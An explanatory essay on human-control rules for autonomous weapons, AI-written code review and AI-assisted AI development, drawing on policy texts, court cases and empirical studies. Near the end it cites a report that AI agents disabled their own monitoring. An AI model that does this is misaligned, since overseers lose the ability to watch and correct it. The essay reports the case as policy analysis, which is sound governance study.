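Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks near a river crossing. Its camera finds an object, which its software identifies as a tank. A person or the software then selects this tank from the five on the bank and approves the attack, and the drone strikes. Either can abort until the last moment, for example because a bus has pulled up beside the tank. Software can do any of these steps.

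The Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels of autonomy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack. An operator-supervised weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon does both without further human input. The first two levels roughly match "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux's gate and switch. At the third level, a person contributes only before launch, by choosing where, when and against what to send the weapon.

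The table shows where five texts put the person.

| Text | Selecting the target | Approving the strike | Aborting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | A person or the weapon, depending on its level | No fixed requirement | The weapon must stop, or ask an operator, if it cannot keep to the intended time and area |
| UN draft, December 2025 | People limit the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks; the weapon may choose within those limits | No fixed requirement | Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it deactivates itself |
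| Red Cross proposal, August 2026 | As in the UN draft, but never people, and only objects that are military by nature | No fixed requirement | As in the UN draft |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Not covered | A person decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Anthropic's contract limit, 2026 | A person takes part here or in the next step | A person takes part here or in the previous step | Not covered |

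None of the first three texts, which are the main general ones, requires a person to approve every strike. One reason is that armed forces already own weapons that would break such a rule. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American rule is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every case. The operator of the ship's gun may only need to judge when to switch it on, but using a drone over a town requires more human judgment.

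The directive adds firmer requirements to this functional test. Weapons must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, with exceptions for uses such as supervised defence of ships and bases. But an official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard to require that people be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it. This interpretation is stricter than the directive, which permits some weapons that no operator can reach after launch.

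The directive does not apply to mines, although a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, which seem to include programs that only suggest targets to an analyst.

In June 2026 President Trump told the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A national security memorandum he signed that month gave the department 90 days to update the directive. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that cites The Washington Post (谭 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

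The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the existing phrase into law. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department could then no longer drop the phrase on its own, but it would still decide in each case what level is appropriate.

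### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners for a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It sounds stricter, but its meaning depends on the conditions attached to it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposed three:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
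2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training.

Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the American directive, and these conditions are similar to the directive's. The two phrases differ more in which alliances support them than in what they would require of a given drone.

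Other proponents add limits on area, time and types of target. Such limits turn part of the functional test into facts that an inspector can check. Suppose the region around the river crossing has ten civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If the commander confines the drone to 5 square kilometres, it passes about 50 civilian vehicles, and the chance that it mistakes at least one for a tank is about 5 per cent. Over 50 square kilometres, it passes 500 and the chance rises to 39 per cent. The commander can also survey the smaller area shortly before launch, so she knows more about what the drone will meet.

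The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), combined the rival words "judgement" and "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures including a legal assessment by a human, a limit on how many attacks the weapon can make by itself, and a ban on significant changes to its mission without human intervention. Its clause on aborting requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a way to destroy or disable itself. A drone that destroys itself after an hour could therefore meet this condition even if nobody could call it back.

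### The lines the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers such measures necessary but not sufficient. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two fixed rules to the UN draft. The first would ban, in all circumstances, autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or with a target profile that represents people. Its wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. An inspector could apply the rule by finding out what the software searches for.

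The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to ordinary service. A tank is much less likely to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon arrives.

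The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. A ban on them would be over-inclusive because it would cover a machine defending an isolated post against an infantry assault with no civilians for miles, though its supporters accept this. It would also be under-inclusive because it would allow a drone that targets only tanks, which may not detect that a tank's crew is surrendering.

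The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable weapons, and the UN draft already contained such a ban. The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight). This prohibition works as a functional test, because whether people can anticipate and limit the effects depends on the weapon and the place. The same drone might be predictable over open sea and unpredictable over a market town. This ban is easier for states to accept than the ban on targeting people, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

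### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted by consensus a report that includes an agreed set of elements for a possible future instrument.

One element defines the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on a weapon's capability rather than its main purpose. The chair also said that a system falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack pick out a particular formation, such as the five tanks on that bank, but inside it if they name a category, such as any tank in the valley,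 and the weapon chooses which to hit.

A rule that depends on capability may be harder to apply than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the group dropped an earlier requirement that a weapon system's parts be "functionally integrated". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that find and strike a target can change from one attack to the next. It may then be impossible to list the parts of the "weapon" in advance, and a sensor might need a legal review merely because it could feed data into an attack.

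The text on human control became weaker at the end of the talks. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger, and warned that anything less would undo their progress (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). On the last day, according to the Washington Post account that 谭 relays, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of provisions that required systems to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

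Austria said publicly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A few days after the vote, Human Rights Watch, which had warned against a weaker text, called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Campaigners evidently valued a text that everyone had accepted, even after it lost provisions they wanted.

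The order of the words also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked that "human" apply to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because, it said, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't demand constant direct control. States could therefore accept the phrase without agreeing on whether it added to their duties.

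The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a mandate. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

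The United States favours voluntary norms. Russia says existing law is adequate and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. China supports further rules but asked only for a mandate that everybody could accept. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

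Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The mine treaty set a clear line, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave it.

### Why the nuclear line was easier

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's published account included the same commitment. The following month, Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

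The nuclear line requires leaders to keep a power they already hold and don't want to give up. It also reserves a single decision, usually for a single person, so it is prominent and unique, like Schelling's river. Any comparable line for conventional weapons would affect weapons that states already own, such as missile-defence guns, homing missiles and mines, and those states would argue over every exception.

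Military rivalry gives countries a stronger reason to automate drone attacks than nuclear launches. When an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage over one that needs a person's approval. An army that agreed to give up such drones would be at a disadvantage if its enemy kept them. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons from submarines gains little by letting a machine decide to launch, so it can keep that decision with people even if it doubts its rival will. A promise to keep people in control is hard to verify in either case, but the nuclear promise depends much less on verification.

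By Kaplow's break-even calculation, a standard would be better here, because the decision almost never arises. The bright-line rule still makes sense because one wrong result could kill millions, and no court could usefully work out afterwards what a standard had required.

The line covers only the decision, not the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A leader who had ten minutes to respond to a mistaken but high-confidence warning from software would still be making the decision personally, as the statement requires. The 2022 commitment is broader, since it covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision. But someone has to judge which actions are critical, so this broader part is a functional test.

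The two countries' later talks produced less in writing. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke noted in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

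Bessent's version would cover far more decisions than the nuclear statement. But even if it were put in writing, it would be weaker in one respect, because it would require only that humans be "involved". An officer who switches on a drone in the morning would meet that requirement for everything the drone does that day.

### A supplier's fixed limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about a fixed line, this one proposed by a supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people entirely out of selecting and engaging targets, and he accepted partly autonomous ones. The Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use. When Anthropic refused, the government designated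 the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not hindered any mission. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, that existing law and policy already governed such uses, and that a private company should not dictate terms to the armed forces. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier might change or withdraw a model during an operation.

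In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Neither court decided whether the limit on autonomous weapons was a good one.

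"Any lawful use" was a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because the relevant Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, bans no weapon, and the president has ordered the department to rewrite it. A contract would have fixed the limit for its duration. The government's best argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should set such limits. That objection would not apply if Congress set them by statute.

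### Twenty seconds per target

Anthropic's limit would not have applied if officers had used Claude to draw up a list of people to attack and then approved each name. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a similar arrangement in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

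At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. Checking that the target was a man catches cases where the software had picked a woman, but not cases where it had picked a male civilian with a militant's name or old phone. If most of the people wrongly identified were male civilians, this check caught hardly any of the errors, even before accounting for automation bias under time pressure.

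The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the definitions in international law and the army's own orders. The army has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one, which would settle much of the disagreement.

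Both accounts meet the rule that "a person approves every strike". By the army's account the approval also served the rule's purpose, but by the officers' account it was close to rubber-stamping. Under most of the texts, this difference would not matter. Lavender fired nothing, so it would probably fall outside the American directive and the UN definition, and the Red Cross's ban applies only to weapons that the definition covers. Of the provisions reportedly deleted in Geneva, the one on human review of AI-identified targets came closest to covering this case. But a 20-second look might have counted as a review unless the text also specified what the reviewer had to examine.

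## Code review: who must approve a change written by AI

Many software teams require a second person to approve every change, however small. This rule is stricter than those in the texts on weapons, even though a team can usually undo a bad change within minutes and nobody can undo an air strike. Programmers made the rule for code written by people, and they now have to decide what it means when a machine wrote the code, reviewed it, or did both.

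### From a written change to a running program

Suppose an engineer at the car lender finds that its software rounds some monthly payments incorrectly. She edits a separate copy of the code and asks colleagues to accept the change by opening a pull request, a page that shows the old and new lines side by side. Automated tests run the new code on sample loans. A colleague reads the lines, asks about anything unclear, and approves the change. The engineer then merges it into the shared code, and the company deploys it by installing the new version on the machines that serve customers, often for a small share of customers first.

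Many teams set their repository, the store that holds the shared code, to refuse a merge until someone other than the author approves the change. This is a bright line, because the software only has to compare account names and count approvals. Its trigger is any change, its reserved step is the approval, and its proof is a log of who approved what and when. But the rule doesn't test whether the approver read the change, so approving a thousand lines after ten seconds leaves the same record of approval as approving them after an hour's reading.

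Finding mistakes is only one reason for the rule. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists sharing knowledge, training newcomers and governance. Even a flawless change can defeat part of the rule's purpose if nobody on the team understands it well enough to maintain it.

### When a machine is the author, the reviewer, or both

Copilot, the AI assistant on the code-hosting site GitHub, can write the rounding fix and open the pull request at the engineer's request. If Copilot counts as the author, she can approve the change as the second person, but if it counts as a tool, she is the author and needs a colleague to approve it. GitHub treats her more like the author. Where a repository requires approvals, her approval of the Copilot change does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it.

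How much review AI-written code gets depends on the same choice. Agarwal's team collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public repositories and sorted the merged ones by who took part in the review. The table gives averages across projects.

| People in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
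| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author examined 65.5 per cent of agent-written changes, against 48 per cent of human-written ones. If the agent counts as a tool, the figure for agent-written changes falls to 25.4 per cent. GitHub's choice seems better for catching errors, because the person who wrote the request is likely to overlook mistakes that came from it. For example, an engineer who misunderstands the lender's rounding rule will approve code that rounds as she asked.

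AI can also review changes. Until 1 September 2026, Copilot left only comments, not approvals, so its reviews did not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*. GitHub then introduced Copilot approvals as a preview feature that is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Once an administrator turns the feature on, Copilot's approval counts toward the required number as a teammate's would, and lapses if anyone adds new code afterwards.

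A repository that requires one approval can now merge an engineer's change with only Copilot's approval, so that no other person has read it. If Copilot's approval also counts on changes that Copilot wrote, nobody may have read them. A second reader is useful for noticing what the writer missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in ten contains an error. If an independent reviewer catches seven in ten of those errors, three changes in a hundred are merged with an error. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code and catches only two in ten, eight in a hundred are merged with an error, although the log lists an author and an approver in both cases.

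### Bans on AI-written contributions

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers, so they cannot rely on an employer to vouch for a contributor. Some refuse AI-written code altogether. On 14 April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted unanimously for a ban, as the Gentoo developer Górny announced. The ban covers any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, so even one suggested line breaks it.

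Gentoo's ban still stood in 2026. A participant in Debian's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a mailing-list debate in February, cited it as existing policy, and the forum user tinsukE quoted it later in the year. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo, so Gentoo can still package outside software whose developers used AI. For example, it distributes the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and accepts AI-assisted changes, so Gentoo users may run plenty of AI-written code.

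The NetBSD operating system project accepts code from a language model only with prior written approval from its core group. Under *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), such code is "presumed to be tainted", meaning that its licence may not allow NetBSD to distribute it. NetBSD does not appear to have withdrawn the rule.

The third well-known ban is from QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. Under its *Code provenance* policy, QEMU declines any contribution "if use of AI is either known or suspected", so maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, don't need proof to reject one. Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging as long as its output stays out of the patch, the set of changes they submit. The ban exists because every contributor must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the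 right to submit the code, and QEMU doubts that anyone can honestly say this about a model's output. The ban was unchanged on 12 October 2026, according to the catalogue Open Source Says No.

QEMU came close to adopting a more graded rule. In May, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of 20 lines or fewer. Other uses would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Bonzini argued that QEMU could easily remove a test or a small fix if its AI-written code was found to copy someone else's. The limits would also hold down reviewers' work, since AI reduces the work of writing a patch but not of understanding it.

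Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied that the two reasons call for different rules. A maintainer willing to do extra reviewing can sensibly waive a limit meant to spare maintainers. But copied code endangers the whole project, so no single maintainer should be able to make exceptions to a rule meant to prevent it. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that copying was very unlikely. Maydell's argument is stronger, because a maintainer can know QEMU well without knowing what was in the model's training data.

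By Schelling's argument, a limit of 20 lines is also hard to defend against a proposal for 25. A contributor with a 60-line fix can try splitting it into three patches. A total ban avoids both problems, but it excludes even a spelling correction in a comment.

Other projects have loosened or tightened their rules. Libreboot, which replaces the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November 2026 and now aims to reduce AI-written contributions, with exceptions where necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). Meilisearch, which makes a search engine, went from requiring disclosure to refusing AI-generated content in "external contributions", so the rule doesn't cover its own staff. *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that members of Codeberg, a nonprofit host for free software,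 voted in July to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated. Applying that ban requires a functional test, because someone has to decide whether "mostly" covers a program that a person designed entirely and a model typed.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of the 281 policies, 14.9 per cent forbid AI in code and 83.3 per cent permit or encourage it. Permission usually comes with conditions. A high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code, is required by 67.3 per cent of the policies, and 48.8 per cent require disclosure.

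### A signature, a label and a duty to answer

The Linux kernel combines a bright line with a duty that is hard to check. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* policy, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a patch's origin, because only a human can legally do so. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, check the licence, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it. Anyone can see whether a person signed the patch, but it is harder to tell whether that person reviewed the code. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

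The kernel also asks for an "Assisted-by" label. It originally named the model, but Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, called this free advertising for proprietary software companies and had the label shortened in July to "Assisted-by: LLM". The label is now the same whether a model suggested one line or wrote a whole driver. In the discussion of Brauner's patch, Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before applying patches. Reviewers would have learned more from the label Bonzini proposed for QEMU, which stated what the AI had done, for example "tests, docs" or "code (refactoring)".

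LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions), emphasizes that contributors should understand their changes. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that its volunteers had seen more nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM now lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review all the output before they ask anyone else to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about it during review, and newcomers should start with small changes that they fully understand.

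A reviewer can quickly test whether a contributor meets this duty by asking, for example, why a function rounds down and not up. This resembles the oral examination that Etingof and Gerovitch want for mathematicians, but the exchange happens in writing, so a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot. That probably explains why, in the survey by Hora and colleagues, more policies forbid AI in comments and discussions (27.8 per cent) than in the code itself.

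The table applies the open-source rules to a 15-line bug fix that a chatbot wrote. In one case the contributor has read and understood the fix, and in the other she has not looked at it.

| Project | She understands the fix | She has not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, for its own code | Refused | Refused |
| NetBSD | Refused without prior written approval | Refused without prior written approval |
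| QEMU | Refused | Refused |
| QEMU, under Bonzini's proposal | Allowed, with a label | Breaks the rule |
| Linux kernel | Allowed, with her signature and a label | Breaks the rule, but the signature looks the same |
| LLVM | Allowed | Breaks the rule, which a question may expose |

### What companies require

Unlike an open-source project, a company can order its staff to review code. After a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. The Financial Times obtained the internal messages, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. A briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes engineers had made with generative AI. Amazon called its review of the site's availability "part of normal business", according to *Amazon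 holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Amazon also disputes the diagnosis. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* summarises Amazon's account, in which only one incident involved AI tools directly and the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If that is right, a senior engineer's review of the code might not have prevented the outage.

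The rule depends on the engineer's rank and on whether they used AI. Amazon can look up the rank but has to find out whether AI was used. The rule could also overload the senior engineers who approve changes. If one senior engineer signs off for eight colleagues who each finish five AI-assisted changes a day, spending 15 minutes on each change would take her ten hours a day. Spending three minutes on each would take two hours, but she would probably be approving changes without properly reviewing them.

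A second Amazon measure applied whether or not AI wrote the code. For 90 days, engineers working on affected systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Because the rule depended on which system a change touched, engineers could not avoid it by not disclosing that they used AI.

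Rules that allow AI approval also sort changes by risk. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes can limit it to certain file paths, so a company could allow it for documentation and tests but not for payment code. GitHub's announcement names no company that does this. File paths are easy to check but only roughly indicate risk. A spelling correction in the payment folder would need a person's approval, while a one-line configuration change that could take down a whole website might not.

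Open-source projects already seem to sort changes informally by type when deciding which ones a human reviews. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 69 per cent of merged agent changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41 per cent of those that reorganised code and 25 per cent of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was only about 8 to 14 per cent across all types.

### Whether reviewers keep pace

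*VeeReview* (2026) notes that the AIDev dataset holds 932,791 pull requests written by AI agents, from 116,211 repositories. Hora's team cites estimates that close to 30 per cent of GitHub projects, and 76 per cent of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026.

Reviewers have caught up by the simplest measure, whether a change gets any human review. In the repositories that Agarwal's team studied, the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written changes, about 14 per cent. (These figures pool all changes, so they differ from the project averages above.) *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no record of human review for 61.4 per cent of agent pull requests. Those pull requests appear to date from 2025, before most of the improvement.

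Merge times are harder to interpret, because they include the hours a pull request waits in a queue and so do not show how long anyone spent reading it. The median agent change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written changes rose from about five hours to eight. Comments are a little more direct as evidence of review, and half of the agent changes received none, compared with 38 per cent of the human-written ones. When reviewers do engage, agent code takes more work. A study of 278,790 review conversations, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites, found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

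*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which reviewers accepted agent changes less often than human ones. Watanabe and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they matched pull requests written with Claude Code to human-written ones from the same authors and projects. They still found a lower acceptance rate for the Claude Code requests. In the AIDev data, reviewers rejected 46.41 per cent of the fixes that agents proposed.

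A rejection is often weak evidence about the code, though. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which only 35.7 per cent of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Ehsani and colleagues found that most rejections came from duplicates, failing builds or tests, and reviewers abandoning the pull request. Merge statistics count an abandoned pull request as a refusal, but it is evidence that a reviewer did not keep pace.

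There is less evidence on defects. One study used static analysis, which automatically scans code for likely faults, to trace problems that agents had introduced, and found that 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version of the code. Some of these may be harmless, and the figure has no human baseline for comparison. Rahman and Shihab found that people modify agent code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections.

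Reviewers are therefore looking at most agent changes that are merged, probably with less discussion than they give each other's changes. Studies conflict on whether reviewers are paying more or less attention over time. Yu and colleagues followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less as they got used to agents, contrary to the trend in Agarwal's data. Both findings could be true if more people are reviewing agent code but each is looking less closely.

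### Judging the code by what is shown about it

Reading every line is worthwhile only when preventing the errors it catches matters more than the reader's time. A team can instead ask for evidence that the code works, regardless of who wrote or read it. Tests are the most familiar kind of evidence. Maydell pointed out that AI-written code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only "human eyeballs" check AI-written documentation.

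Tests catch fewer mistakes when the same model writes both the tests and the code. If the model has misunderstood the lender's rounding rule, its test will expect the wrong payment and the code will pass. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU addressed part of this by asking contributors to confirm that a regression test, which guards against an old bug, fails without the fix and passes "for the right reason". A machine can run the test on the old code to check that it fails, but only someone who knows the lender's rule can judge whether it passes for the right reason.

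A staged release gathers evidence from real use. Suppose the lender's system handles a million requests an hour, and a new fault makes one request in 10,000 fail. If the lender sends 1 per cent of requests to the new version, the fault causes about one failure an hour instead of a hundred. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63 per cent after an hour and over 99 per cent after five. This works for faults that monitoring can detect. A security hole may cause no errors until an attacker finds it, and a payment that is wrong by a penny may trigger no alarm.

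A machine-checked proof can rule out such hidden faults. An engineer or a model states a precise property of a program, for instance that no input makes it read memory outside its own area, and writes a proof that the code has this property. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, whether that is a person or a model.

Until recently such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use). In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found.

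A proof establishes only the property that was proved. Anthropic's proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs, multiple threads, or programs that use the library differently from the test programs. They also do not show that the library computes the right answer. The lender's rounding function could be proved memory-safe even if it returned zero for every loan.

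Someone could catch that error by trying to prove that the payments add up to the loan plus the interest, but she would first have to think of that requirement and state it correctly. This suggests that the step reserved for a person could instead be reading and approving the statement, which may be ten lines long when the code is thousands. The team would need a new proof whenever the code changed. It would also still need people who understand the program, since newcomers would not learn how it works from a proof.

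A company that merges changes based on evidence can write most of the conditions as plain facts: the tests pass, the new test fails on the old code, the proof checker accepts the proof, and errors did not rise during a one-day rollout at 1 per cent. It still has to judge which evidence is enough for which change, but it does so once for each kind of change instead of once for each pull request. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours the approach wherever AI produces changes by the thousand.

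### AI that helps to build AI

At an AI company, a flawed change can affect the next model, which may then write later changes. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a laboratory should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Anyone can check the number of days, but it takes judgment to decide whether a model is "much stronger", or whether writing one test for the training code counts as helping. The alternative is to let the model start once someone judges the risk acceptable. Amodei's plan also includes such judgments, through mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. A judgment can take as long as the evidence requires, but a laboratory with a rival close behind has a strong reason to finish early. The evidence may also be incomplete, since AI agents have already weakened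 the monitoring meant to watch them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). With a fixed wait, a laboratory gains nothing by rushing its judgment, but it could let all 90 days pass without testing anything. The wait is therefore most useful as a minimum length for the assessment, with the decision to proceed still depending on what the assessors find.

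## Whether inspectors can tell that a rule was broken

If a laboratory ended a 90-day wait on day 60, an inspector could prove the breach by comparing two dates. It would be much harder to prove that the laboratory had ignored a risk during the wait. Hiring rules also differ in how easily an inspector can prove a breach. The table lists four duties that might apply to an employer that uses software to rank job applicants.

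| Duty | What an inspector must observe to prove a breach |
|---|---|
| A manager signs every rejection | A letter without a signature |
| The employer tells applicants when it uses AI | A letter that doesn't mention AI, and software that ran anyway |
| The employer has the software audited if its score counts for more than anything else | A missing audit, and how the employer weighed the score |
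| A manager considers each applicant properly | What the manager read and thought about |

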